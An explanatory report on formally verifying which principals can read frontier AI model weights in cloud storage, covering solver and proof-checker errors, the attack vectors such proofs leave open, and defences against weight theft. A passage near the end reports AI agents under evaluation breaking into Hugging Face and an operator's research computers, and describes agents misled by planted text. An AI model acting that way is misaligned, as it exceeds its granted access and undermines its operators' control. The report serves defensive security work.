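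If the file's group is "research" and the group has 60 members with access to the folders, all 60 can copy the weights. A script can check this by going through the users and files, without a solver. But it also has to account for how the machines identify users, because some network file systems trust the user number that each machine sends. On those systems, an engineer with administrator rights on one training machine can pose as the file's owner.

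A solver becomes useful when a platform adds its own permission rules, with wildcards, on top of the file system. *CloudSec* (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source tool for such cases. The user defines the parts of a policy in Python, such as a user name, a file path and an action, and the tool translates the policies for the solvers Z3 and cvc5. The definitions for Tapis, a platform that thousands of researchers use to manage data and run computations, took fewer than 20 lines.

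For one Tapis project, CloudSec generated more than 3,000 policies from the platform's permission records and proved that only users with the role "admin-scientist" could read and write files in a protected folder. This is very close to the claim an AI company would want to prove about a folder of weights. But the proof covers only access through Tapis, and an administrator of the underlying storage might be able to access the files without it.

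Like Zelkova, CloudSec needed more than one solver, because each failed to find some proofs. In one test, cvc5 proved that every path beginning with "/sys1" also begins with "/", but Z3 never finished. On another small example, with two deny statements, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded.

### A gateway in front of the weights

The company could put an internal gateway in front of the weight files. The gateway would be the only program that can read the weights, and would offer other programs a few permitted operations. The company would write the gateway's access rules itself, so it could choose a language that is easy to analyse.

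Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, is a good candidate. Like AWS's access policies, it denies requests by default and lets a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule. But its designers planned for analysis from the start and left out features, such as loops, that would make policies hard to analyse. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that translate Cedar policies into formulas and pass them to a solver.

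AWS has used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove two properties of the translation. If the analysis confirms a claim, the claim holds for every possible request, and if it reports a violation, at least one request violates the claim. Anyone can inspect Cedar's code and proofs, whereas outsiders have to take Amazon's word that Zelkova's formulas match a private authorization engine.

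The tools can compare two versions of a set of policies. In AWS's example, users of a photo-sharing service may view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three simpler ones, including a rule that forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because the rule also stops people from viewing their own private photos. If the developer instead makes privacy an exception to the rule for public images, the two versions are equivalent.

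For a weights gateway, the dangerous result is "more permissive". Suppose the rules let TrainJob load the full weights but let Eval only send text to the model. If an engineer changes the rules so that Eval can also load the weights, the comparison will mark the new rules as more permissive for that action. The company could block any such change until someone approves it. AWS describes its command-line tool as a starting point for exploration, so the company would probably need to build this check into its own release process.

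The proof about Cedar doesn't cover the rest of the gateway. The gateway must check every request with Cedar and supply correct facts about the requester. If it identifies Eval as TrainJob, Cedar will apply the rules correctly but to the wrong principal. As with any restricted interface, the files behind the gateway still need a separate proof.

### One claim across several providers

None of these research tools proves an access claim that spans several cloud providers. Gouglidis and colleagues cover Google Cloud, and Parisel covers Azure's permission sets but leaves AWS and Google Cloud for future work. CloudSec's design could accommodate several providers, but Stubbs and colleagues had not yet applied it to AWS or Kubernetes. They also mention QUACKY, which handles both AWS and Azure policies, but it measures how permissive policies are rather than determining who can reach any copy of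 the weights.

The company can still divide the claim into one proof for each copy:

> for every copy *c* and principal *p*, if *p* can get usable weights from *c*, then *p* is approved for *c*

Each proof can use the tool that suits its provider. The approved set has to list the identities in each system, because the program that runs as Inference on AWS will have a different name on Google Cloud. A gateway simplifies the proofs if it is the only approved reader of every copy.

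However, the search for people who can take on an approved identity has to extend across clouds. If a Google service account accepts sign-ins from Copier, anyone who can use Copier on AWS may also be able to read the Google copy. The graph therefore has to include identities from every provider, with arrows for the sign-ins between them.

The company also has to combine the lists of people who can get each copy before comparing the total with RAND's limit. It had already found 80 people who could get the weights from AWS. If none of the 15 analysts on Google Cloud is among them, the total is 95. Neither provider's analyser would show that total, even if it reports correctly on its own copy.

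## Checking that the answer is right and stays right

When a solver finds no witness, the company concludes that nobody outside the approved set can get the weights. That conclusion can be wrong if the solver has a bug, if its formula doesn't match the real authorization engine, or if the analyst missed a relevant policy. It can also go out of date as soon as somebody changes a policy.

### Errors in solvers

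A witness is easy to check. If the solver returns a request from Eval to read "weights/part-001", an analyst can put those values into the formula, or send the request and see whether it succeeds. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the analyst has no request to test, and if the solver is wrong, the analyst would miss somebody who has access.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes wrong "no solution" answers from several solvers, including Z3, which Zelkova uses. One test asked for a set *B* that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 in its default configuration answered that no such set exists. Philipp reported this and two other faults in November 2026, and Z3's maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

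That fault shouldn't affect access policies, because Zelkova's formulas use strings, numbers and bits and don't need sets. Still, it shows that a mature solver can give a wrong answer to a very small problem.

Zelkova takes the first answer from any of its solvers, so a single faulty solver can decide the result. A company with only a few questions about its weights could wait for two solvers to give the same answer. This would catch many errors but not all, since different solvers can share a fault. Philipp found that Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for problems about bits, both misread the same construct in the standard input language.

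### Proofs that a separate program can check

A solver can also output a proof of its answer for another program to check. Tinelli argues in *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* that this is the practical way to gain confidence in the answer, because modern solvers are too large and complex to prove correct.

Take the claim that the invented company's bucket policy lets nobody outside accounts 111 and 222 read the weights. A proof that no counterexample exists could look like this:

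1. The principal is "111/Inference", is "111/Copier" or begins with "222/" (from the bucket policy).
2. The principal doesn't begin with "111/" (because it must be an outsider).
3. The principal doesn't begin with "222/" (for the same reason).
4. The principal isn't "111/Inference" (from line 2).
5. The principal isn't "111/Copier" (from line 2).
6. Lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 contradict each other.

Each derived line lists the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. The checker can therefore be much smaller than a solver, and in some cases small enough for people to prove it correct.

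Access policies need proofs about strings, which are fairly new. The solver cvc5 was the first to produce them. In an early test by its developers, every proof was complete for string problems that didn't involve length, but 20% of the proofs for problems that did had holes, which are steps the reader has to take on trust. Access policies can involve length, because the constraint that keeps the pieces of a wildcard pattern from overlapping depends on the length of the string.

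The share of proofs that pass also depends on the checker. *Lean-SMT* (2025) compares two checkers on about 21,600 proofs from cvc5. Ethos, a fast checker designed for cvc5's format, verified 98% of them, and the Lean-based tool verified 71%. However, users of the Lean-based tool have to trust only Lean's small core, whereas users of Ethos have to trust both the checker and the written definitions of cvc5's more than 600 proof rules. A proof that fails may still be correct, because the checker may not support one of its steps. Both tools accept proofs with holes after checking the other steps, so the company should ask whether a proof has any.

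Proof checkers have bugs too. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker, reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight. It read 010 as 8 and accepted an invalid proof that two compatible conditions contradict each other.

A solver can also produce a correct proof for the wrong question. Its input may contain temporary assumptions that a later command removes. Sundance, a new solver, ignored those commands, so it could prove that a problem had no solution when the contradiction depended on an assumption that had been removed. An analyst might test a proposed deny statement, remove it and then ask about the current policies. A solver with this fault could report that nobody has access, and its proof would be valid for policies that include the deny statement. The checker therefore has to read the original question itself and confirm that the proof answers it. The solver and checker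 also need the same definitions, and cvc5's *Proof format* warns that its proof rules treat some operators differently from the common standard for solvers.

To avoid such problems, Philipp had AI agents build a set of checkers and prove them correct. These checkers accepted proofs for all 3,726 solver queries in an evaluation on program code. But they don't support strings, so they couldn't check proofs about most access policies.

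Producing proofs takes extra time, though Tinelli reports that the overhead is small on standard problems and on problems supplied by industrial partners. AWS, which partly funded that work, wants proofs for Zelkova's "no solution" answers but also needs those answers quickly. A company that runs its own analyser hourly can easily tolerate the delay. It can't produce proofs for IAM Access Analyzer's findings, because AWS doesn't give customers the formulas behind them.

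### Testing the model against the engine

Even a perfect solver gives wrong answers if the formula doesn't match what the authorization engine does. Barnett and colleagues tested their model of how AWS combines policies against the engine itself and against a program they wrote by following AWS's public documentation as literally as possible.

Choosing the test cases was difficult. Randomly generated policies and requests are mostly meaningless, and the policies are too complex for tools that work out test inputs from a program's code. Barnett and colleagues instead listed the ways in which the results of individual policies can combine. Each policy can allow a request, deny it explicitly or not mention it, so six policies, for instance, would give

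> 3⁶ = 729

combinations. Covering all the types of policy and principal took about 1,500 cases.

The model and the engine agreed on every case. The program based on the documentation was wrong in two unusual situations, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One situation involved NotPrincipal, which applies a statement to everybody except the principals it lists. The documentation hadn't fully explained how NotPrincipal works with permissions boundaries, and now warns customers not to use it to deny access when the users or roles concerned have a boundary. An analyser built from the old documentation could have given the wrong answer for a weights bucket, where this problem can easily arise because "deny everybody except Inference, Copier and TrainJob" is a natural use of NotPrincipal.

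The tests covered what happens when a bucket policy allows a request and a boundary doesn't, but deliberately left out the details inside each policy, such as the many ways a bucket policy can allow a request. If Zelkova interpreted a wildcard or a date incorrectly, the 1,500 cases probably wouldn't reveal it. Barnett and colleagues considered this acceptable because Zelkova had already been tested and used for years.

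Outsiders can't inspect the engine's code, as they can Cedar's, and Barnett and colleagues say they can't share the exact translation into formulas.

A customer can still test the engine from outside. The invented company could copy its policies to spare accounts, put a harmless file in the test bucket, and have each of the seven roles try to read it. The analyser should predict all seven results. The company should add cases for every condition and wildcard in its real policies, because Barnett and colleagues' tests provide the least evidence about those. It should also repeat the tests when AWS changes its policy language.

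### Amazon's verified engine

Amazon has also applied proof to the engine itself. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe a four-year project to replace the old engine with one that behaves identically and is proved to follow a precise specification. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code should do and a verifier checks that it does.

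The specification describes the rules as simply as possible, without regard to speed. For example, a pattern beginning with an asterisk matches a text in either of two cases:

- The rest of the pattern matches the whole text, so the asterisk stands for nothing.
- The same pattern matches the text without its first character, so the asterisk covers that character.

People can see that this definition of pattern matching is right, but a program that followed it directly could take exponentially long. The production code uses a faster method, and the proof shows that both give the same answer for every pattern and text.

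The team also proved 52 general properties of the specification, including the rule that an explicit deny overrides any allow. None of this guaranteed that the specification matched the old engine, so they compared the two on generated requests. Because nearly all random requests would have been denied at once, the team wrote generators that made policies and requests likely to match each other. The tests found 13 differences between the specification and the old engine.

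Throughout 2023, the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, without affecting the decisions customers received. The team began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. They found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, they had dropped milliseconds from dates and times because policy changes can take seconds to spread across the cloud anyway. The old engine kept the milliseconds, which occasionally changed the decision. Other mismatches involved wildcards and unusual characters.

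The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about as many as AWS handles in 12 days. Amazon put it into service in early 2024 and ran the old engine in the background for another month without finding any differences. The new engine was also about three times faster.

This is strong evidence that the engine follows its specification, but weaker evidence about Zelkova, because Chakarov and colleagues don't describe a proof that Zelkova's formulas match that specification. The 20 differences show how easy it is to model the engine incorrectly, since even specialists with access to its source code got details wrong. The late mismatches that Chakarov and colleagues describe involve the kind of detail that Barnett and colleagues' tests skip.

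Some parts of the verified engine still have to be trusted. The team translated the Dafny code into Java with their own compiler, which they tested but didn't prove correct. They also wrote descriptions of the Java libraries by hand, and Dafny's verifier relies on SMT solvers. The comparison on real requests would probably have exposed any serious error in these parts.

### Missing policies and accounts

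The solver analyses only the policies that the analyst gives it. If the analyst forgets Ace's identity policy in Barnett and colleagues' example, the solver reports that Ace can't read the Photo bucket. That answer follows correctly from the policies it received, but Ace can read the bucket in the real cloud.

A missing account can do more damage. Suppose the invented company buys a start-up and adds its account, 333, to the bucket policy and the key policy, but the script that collects identity policies still covers only accounts 111 and 222. Account 333 has a role called Research that may read every bucket and use every key. Research isn't in the solver's input, so the solver finds no witness, even though Research can download the weights.

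The analyst can guard against known gaps by assuming the worst:

- If a policy that could grant access is missing, assume that it grants everything.
- If a policy that could deny access is missing, assume that it denies nothing.

With these rules, the solver would assume every possible role in account 333 has full permissions in its own account. It would return one of these roles as a witness, and somebody would investigate. The rules can cause false alarms, but they can't cause the solver to miss access that exists.

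The proof doesn't cover anything missing from the solver's input, such as a forgotten copy of the weights in another bucket. The company therefore needs a separate inventory to compare with that input. The accounts, buckets and keys that the script read should match the cloud provider's lists. The script should also stop with an error if it can't read a policy, because if it skips the policy, the result will look like a complete proof.

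### Checking changes

A proof covers the policies as they were when the script read them, so it doesn't account for later edits. The solver can still find access that those policies will grant in the future, such as permission for Eval to decrypt the weights from next January, because the time of the request is a variable in the formula.

The company could run the check before a change takes effect, at the moment of the change, or at regular intervals afterwards:

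| When the check runs | Changes it catches | How long access could last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | Those that go through the company's release process | No time for these changes; indefinitely for others |
| At the moment of change | Those that the provider's built-in check covers | No time for these changes; indefinitely for others |
| At regular intervals | Any harmful change still in place at the next scan | The interval, plus the time to scan and respond |

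Checking changes before making them gives the strongest guarantee. If the claim holds now, and the company rejects every change that would break it, the claim will continue to hold. Amazon checks changes to its own organisation policies this way. AWS lets customers check that a proposed policy doesn't grant certain access or make a resource public, and preview who outside the account would gain access to a bucket. The preview wouldn't show Backup gaining access, because Backup is in the same account as the bucket, so the company would also have to run its own combined check.

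The company has to check changes one at a time. Suppose Backup has lost its permission to decrypt, and two engineers propose changes on the same morning. The first adds the account-wide statement to the key policy, which passes because no unapproved role in account 111 that can read the bucket currently has permission to decrypt. The second gives Backup permission to decrypt with all keys, which passes because the key policy doesn't yet let identity policies grant access. Once both changes take effect, Backup can get the weights. The solver would find the problem if the company applied the first change before checking the second.

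Checking beforehand also fails if an administrator can edit a policy directly in the cloud console. The company can use an organisation policy to deny such edits to everyone except the role that its release process uses, but that role then becomes one of the most sensitive in the company.

When somebody tries to attach a bucket policy, Block Public Access has the storage service call Zelkova and wait for the result before accepting the policy. This check runs however the person makes the change, but the service still accepts a policy that gives access to one wrong account, because that policy isn't public.

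Periodic scans catch changes that got past the other checks. If scans run every hour and take five minutes, and somebody needs 25 minutes to respond, unwanted access could last 90 minutes, which is long enough to copy the weights. The company can shorten the delay by also starting a scan whenever a policy change appears in the cloud's logs. The regular scans then catch any change whose notification goes missing. Access Analyzer uses both kinds of scan, on the schedule described earlier.

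### When the solver doesn't answer

If the solver times out during AWS's check for public access, AWS treats the bucket as public. This is the safe choice for secrecy, because a timeout never counts as proof that the bucket is private. But it can lock out people who should have access, even if nobody has changed the policy.

Upgrading the solver can cause timeouts on queries that the old version answered. AWS planned to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, and compared them on about 15,000 of Zelkova's harder queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 couldn't, but timed out on others that CVC4 had answered. If AWS had switched anyway, some private buckets would have counted as public and their rightful users would have lost access. AWS also uses these checks for connected devices, so a timeout could in principle stop someone from opening a smart lock.

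AWS and cvc5's developers fixed the cause of some of the timeouts, but CVC4 was still about twice as fast as cvc5 on many easier queries, so AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it. Keeping old solvers avoids sudden failures, but AWS has to maintain them and fix any bugs in them.

Small differences in how a query is written can also affect solving time. AWS reordered the parts of the same queries and renamed their variables, which doesn't change the correct answer. Solving times varied, especially for cvc5, which timed out on some queries it had previously answered. Reordering a policy without changing its meaning could have the same effect.

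For the weights, the right response to a timeout depends on when it happens. If the company is checking a proposed change, it can reject the change and keep the old policy, and nobody loses access. If a regular scan times out, cutting off Inference automatically would stop the company from serving its model, even though the most likely explanation is a slow solver. It would be better to alert somebody, try again with a longer limit and look for recent changes. Because the company has only a few questions to answer, it can give the solver an hour, whereas AWS allows seconds. It should also test any new solver version on its past queries before relying on it.

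### What a reviewer should ask to see

A check that always passes looks the same as one that works. Philipp's project planted seven kinds of test that always pass, including one that compared a file with itself, to see whether its automatic controls would catch them. The controls initially accepted all seven. A reviewer should therefore see the company's check fail at least once, for example on a copy of the policies that gives Eval permission to decrypt.

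Philipp's project also attaches to each result a list of everything the reader still has to trust. A reviewer of an access claim could ask for the following:

- the exact claim, the approved set and the actions that count as reading or decrypting
- the accounts, policies, keys, grants and copies that the analysis covered, with the time it read them and any it couldn't read
- for each "no solution" answer, a proof that a separate program has checked, with any holes marked, or at least the same answer from two solvers
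- recent tests that compare the analyser's predictions with the real engine's decisions, including the conditions and wildcards in the company's own policies
- the witness that the solver returned for the deliberately faulty policies
- a record of every policy change since the proof, showing which ones the company checked before they took effect
- every query that timed out, and what the company did about it.

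## What a correct proof leaves unprotected

Suppose the invented company has correctly proved that only its Inference, Copier and TrainJob roles can read and decrypt the weights. The solver has no bugs, the formulas match the authorization engine, and the analysis covers every copy of the weights that the company has on record. A thief can still get the weights by acting as one of those roles, or by taking them from a place where the policies don't apply.

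### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems, though mostly to steal things other than model weights.

A policy proof closes an attack vector if the attack can't work while the claim it proves is true. It narrows a vector if the attack still works, but only against the approved roles and whoever can use them. It leaves a vector untouched if the attack doesn't depend on who has permission. RAND doesn't sort its list this way, and some of the placements below are judgement calls.

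| Category | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical access | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 3 | 0 |
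| Human intelligence | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 21 | 16 |

The proof closes only one vector, incorrect configuration, and only the part that concerns access policies. RAND's examples include storage buckets that exposed airline data and consumer credit records to the internet. A proof that no outsider can read a bucket rules out such exposure, but it doesn't check the configuration of a firewall or a web server.

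Most of the narrowed vectors involve taking over a person's account or a machine. If a thief guesses a salesperson's password, the proof guarantees that this account can't read the weights, so the thief has to find one that can. Two of the physical vectors are also narrowed, because an infected USB stick or a laptop left in a hotel room gives the thief whatever access the victim has.

The attack vectors that the proof doesn't cover include flaws in the authorization engine's code and in the encryption it relies on. They also include attempts to reconstruct a model, or train an imitation of it, from its answers to ordinary customers. Two of the human intelligence vectors are an investor pressuring the company into sharing access and the company's leaders secretly agreeing to share it. Either one changes the set of approved readers, and the solver will correctly confirm the new set.

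Some vectors could go in more than one column. A hidden microphone might pick up an engineer's password, which would help an attacker only if that engineer could reach the weights, but a tap on a cable might capture the weights directly. Moving a few entries wouldn't change the overall result much.

The totals don't measure risk, because some attacks are far more common than others. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches. In over 11% of them, the organisation disclosed information by accident, and almost 12% had some physical element. The breaches involved all kinds of data, and accidental disclosure includes much more than mistakes in cloud policies, so errors that a solver could catch probably account for only a small share of the breaches.

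### The Capital One breach

RAND classifies the 2019 Capital One breach as a configuration error. The error was in a firewall, and the bank's access policies allowed every read the thief made.

Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, the FBI's first account of the case, describes the theft. The firewall was supposed to filter requests to a web application, but a mistake in its settings let outside commands reach a server and run there. The thief used this to obtain credentials for the firewall's role, listed more than 700 of the bank's storage buckets, and copied data from those the role had permission to read. The data included personal information about 98 million Americans, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on an appeal over the sentence. A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer fraud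 in 2022.

The second role in Hu and Khurshid's account doesn't appear in the complaint. The firewall's role both listed the buckets and copied the data, according to the complaint.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that by sending the commands, Thompson "implicitly represented" that they came from users with permission to send them. The authorization engine couldn't have detected this deception, because it checks which role a request comes from and has no information about who obtained the role's credentials.

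Whether a policy proof would have prevented the theft depends on the claim being proved. A check for public access would have passed, because the buckets weren't public. If the bank had written an approved set for each bucket and left out the firewall's role, a solver would have identified that role as having access without approval. If the bank had included the role, the proof would have succeeded and the theft could still have happened.

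The court documents don't explain why the role had permission to read credit card applications, and it probably didn't need that permission. Martini reports that, over more than six months, the role opened one of the stolen files only on the day of the theft. Someone who had to justify each name on a list of who had access would have had a good chance of noticing this role.

The same thief attacked many other AWS customers. The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, downloading it "if the credentials permitted". Some of the other organisations may have lost nothing because the stolen credentials had too few permissions, although the court didn't say how many. This is some evidence that narrowing a role's permissions limits the damage when somebody steals its credentials.

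The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud (OCC, 2020). Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020), a law firm's summary of the findings, also mentions shortcomings in network security controls and in protection against data loss. An AI company could have the same shortcomings and still prove its claim about who can read its model weights.

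### Insiders with an approved role

At the invented company, 80 people can get the weights without breaking any rule in the policies. Three of them can use Copier, and any of the three could copy the files to a personal account. The engine would allow this just as it allows Copier's normal work.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. Recruiting an insider may also be easier than people expect, because a foreign agency doesn't have to reveal who it is or what it wants. Its recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness if an employee thinks the company is too secretive, or as someone trying to slow AI down if the employee thinks it is advancing too fast. Cuba recruited an American intelligence official who opposed US policy in Central America, and she spied for well over a decade. Other agencies threaten people's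 families, or train a candidate who then applies for a job.

Background checks are of limited use against someone who is honest when hired but is deceived by a recruiter years later. RAND therefore recommends, from SL3 upwards, screening people with access to the weights every six months and training their colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, but in the rest it seems that nobody noticed or mentioned anything.

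Requiring several people's approval protects more directly against a lone insider. If Copier is a program that waits for two approvals, none of its three users can make a copy alone. The company can apply the same rule to changes in the code that runs as Inference or TrainJob. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for instance by using an emergency option to force a change through. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and putting it into use. Otherwise, somebody who has taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

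### Stolen credentials and signed links

A thief with a working credential has the same permissions as its rightful holder. Passwords backed by a code from a phone offer limited protection. RAND found a criminal service, sold for $400 a month, that could get past such codes. RAND recommends hardware security keys, which resist phishing, from SL2 onwards.

Hardware keys protect people's sign-ins, but a machine running as Inference gets its credentials automatically, as the firewall's server did at Capital One. These credentials expire, but copying a one-terabyte model may take only about 13 minutes.

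The company can use policies to make a stolen credential less useful. If the bucket policy denies every read from outside the company's own network, a thief who takes Inference's credentials home can't use them there. The solver can check a stronger claim that includes this condition:

> no *r* has allowed(*r*) and not (approved(*r*) and *r* comes from the company's network)

Martini found that some of the commands used to copy Capital One's data came from a VPN provider's address. A network condition would have blocked those commands, though the thief might still have copied the data through the bank's own server.

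Signed links are a less visible way to share access. Anyone who can use Copier can sign a link to a weight file and send it to a friend. The friend has no account and isn't on any list, but the download counts as a request from Copier, so the original claim remains true. The network condition also stops the link from working outside the company's network, but a colleague inside it could still use the link without having access of their own. The link behind Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure was harder to control because somebody had signed it with a storage key.

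### Hostile code and AI agents

Weights can also leak without a dishonest employee or a stolen password. A training job runs the company's own code and a lot of third-party software, all with TrainJob's permissions. In 2022, according to RAND, a malicious package replaced a component of a preview version of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, and extracted data from the computers that installed it. If the company had installed that version for training, the malicious code would have run with TrainJob's permissions.

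Access policies can't distinguish legitimate code from hostile code running under the same role, but they can limit where the hostile code copies the weights. For example, a solver could prove that the TrainJob role can't write to any bucket outside the company's accounts. Hostile code could still send the weights over an ordinary network connection, which storage policies don't control.

At SL3, RAND wants code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible, and at SL4 it allows only programs that have passed a thorough security review. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other packages. Securing those platforms or building its own would take a company a lot of work. Until that work is done, the company has to assume that some hostile code might get in, and focus on preventing the weights from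 leaving.

AI agents raise a similar problem when they hold working credentials. Suppose the company lets an agent design experiments and submit them as TrainJob. The agent can then read the weights for any purpose, including those its instructions don't allow. An outsider might plant text that misleads the agent. RAND gives an early example in which an application used GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into code, and somebody manipulated the model to gain access to the application's settings.

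An agent may also act against its operator without any outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI said some also gained access to its own research computers. In a survey of experts by Gekker and colleagues, detailed permission systems for agents ranked third in importance, six places above formal verification. Research on how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that runs them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness.

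The company's best option is to give the agent its own role, with no permission to read the weights, and have a separate service check each experiment before running it. The solver can then confirm that the agent's role has no access, just as it does for Deploy. If a change needs two approvals, at least one should come from a person, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and one copy's approval of another's work adds little protection.

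### Places the policies don't cover

The company's inventory can miss copies of the weights. RAND mentions intermediate versions left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to delete. Uber lost user data this way when attackers found backups in a less secure environment outside its live service. At SL2, RAND asks companies either to prevent such copies technically or to search their networks for them regularly.

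Even a recorded copy of the weights loses the key policy's protection once a machine has loaded it. The machines that run inference hold the decrypted weights in memory, where an attacker who controls the machine can read them without sending a request to the storage service. Hardware flaws can also expose the weights. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in some graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, that let one program read data another had left in memory. RAND notes that this data might include weights.

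The company also has to trust its cloud provider. The provider's engineers maintain the machines and the authorization engine, but they aren't principals in the company's policies, so a proof that "no other principal has access" doesn't cover them. RAND recommends that any supplier whose staff could get at sensitive material have security as good as the company's own. The company can ask its provider for evidence of this but has little power to check it.

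The provider's signing keys are another weak point, because the provider uses them to verify who is making a request. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge Microsoft login tokens, and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations. An attacker who could forge credentials for Inference would pass every check in the company's policies, even if the engine applied them correctly.

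Finally, an attacker may physically break into the data centre. Thieves at a Chicago facility overpowered the guard and took server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country. Encryption protects a stolen disk if the key isn't with it, but it offers much less protection against an intruder who can tamper with a running machine and leave it in place.

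### Why a smaller set still helps

Proving who has access is still worthwhile even with so many routes left open, because a smaller proven set leaves fewer people to vet and fewer credentials to steal. If the company screens everyone with access every six months, reducing the set from 80 people to 20 cuts the number of screenings from 160 a year to 40. The proof also makes the screening worthwhile, since checking 20 people carefully does little good if another 60 have access that nobody knows about.

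The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of *n* people helps a thief also works for other failures, such as a stolen credential. If each holder has a chance *p* of failing in a given year, it becomes

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per holder each year | 80 holders | 20 holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 55% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 64% |

If *p* is as high as 5%, a company with 20 holders will still probably have at least one failure within a year, so it also has to protect each holder better.

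The formula assumes independence: one holder's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A single attack can break this assumption by reaching all the holders at once, for example if they sign in through the same identity provider, use the same laptop software or run the same malicious package. RAND reports that intruders who got into the identity provider Okta in 2022 gained access to 366 companies.

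To see the effect, suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of an attack that compromises every holder at once. With *p* at 0.1%, the total risk is

> 1 − 0.98 × 0.999ⁿ

which is 9.5% for 80 holders and 3.9% for 20. The smaller set is still safer, but the advantage has shrunk from almost fourfold to about two and a half times, and no cut in numbers will bring the risk below 2%.

Shared attacks weaken rules that require two people even more. If each of 100 possible approvers has an independent 0.1% risk of failing in a given year, the chance that two fail in the same year is about 0.5%. Including the shared attack raises it to about 2.5%, because that attack supplies both approvals.

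The value of *p* may also rise as the list gets shorter, because a determined intelligence service can put four times as much effort into each of 20 targets as into each of 80. Shortening the list would then help less than the table suggests, at least against attackers who know who is on it. The table is probably more accurate for criminals who send the same deceptive email to everyone in the company.

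### Limits, monitoring and protected hardware

Requiring several people to approve access stops one person with an approved role from acting alone. The company needs other measures against attackers who already control an approved role or machine, and the most useful is a limit on how fast data can leave.

Such a limit works because the weights are large, but a thief can compress them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief willing to do some retraining afterwards can shrink weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size. They estimate that this could shorten a theft over the network from months to days. Their scenario assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the decrypted weights.

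In the earlier example, 50 researchers using their full quotas needed five months to take out a one-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its original size. At a sixteenth, they would need about five weeks, and at a hundredth, six days. RAND advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size, but that margin now looks too small.

Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on models much smaller than frontier models. Their evidence that large models could shrink even further comes partly from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, a weaker test than measuring what the restored model can do. A company setting a limit should still plan for the smaller sizes, because a limit that is too strict only slows research.

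A limit also gives monitoring time to work. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing a theft on each day that it continues, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is

> 0.99ᵀ

A thief who needs 200 days to steal the weights has a 13% chance of escaping notice. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size would shorten the theft to 12.5 days and raise that chance to 88%. The company has to tighten the limit or get much better at detection.

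Better detection is realistic when only a few roles have access and each is used for routine tasks. Capital One's logs recorded the firewall's role listing the bank's buckets on 22 March 2019, which Martini says the role didn't normally do. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, on 17 July, from a stranger's email. An alert for unusual commands could have revealed the theft on the first day, though perhaps not before some of the data was stolen.

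RAND also suggests putting a fake copy of the weights where no employee has any reason to look, and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Many experts think such traps are ineffective, and a trap would not detect an insider who knows where the real files are. Brown and colleagues favour a hidden mark in the weights that helps to identify a stolen copy. They found this cheap and effective, but it works only after the theft.

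Confidential computing protects the weights in memory, because only the protected part of the processor can decrypt them. It also protects them from someone who forges Inference's credentials, or an engineer at the cloud provider who copies the storage. According to RAND, the versions available for graphics processors in 2024 didn't protect against physical attacks, so a company would still need guards and locked rooms. The company would also need several people to approve the code, because anyone who can get a hostile program signed can run it inside the protected part.

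| Remaining risk | Main measures | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider with an approved role | Approval by several people; regular screening | Colleagues work together |
| Stolen credential | Hardware keys; network condition; monitoring | The thief works from inside the network |
| Signed link | Network condition | A colleague inside the network uses it |
| Hostile code under a service role | Code review by two people; output limits | A compressed copy leaves slowly |
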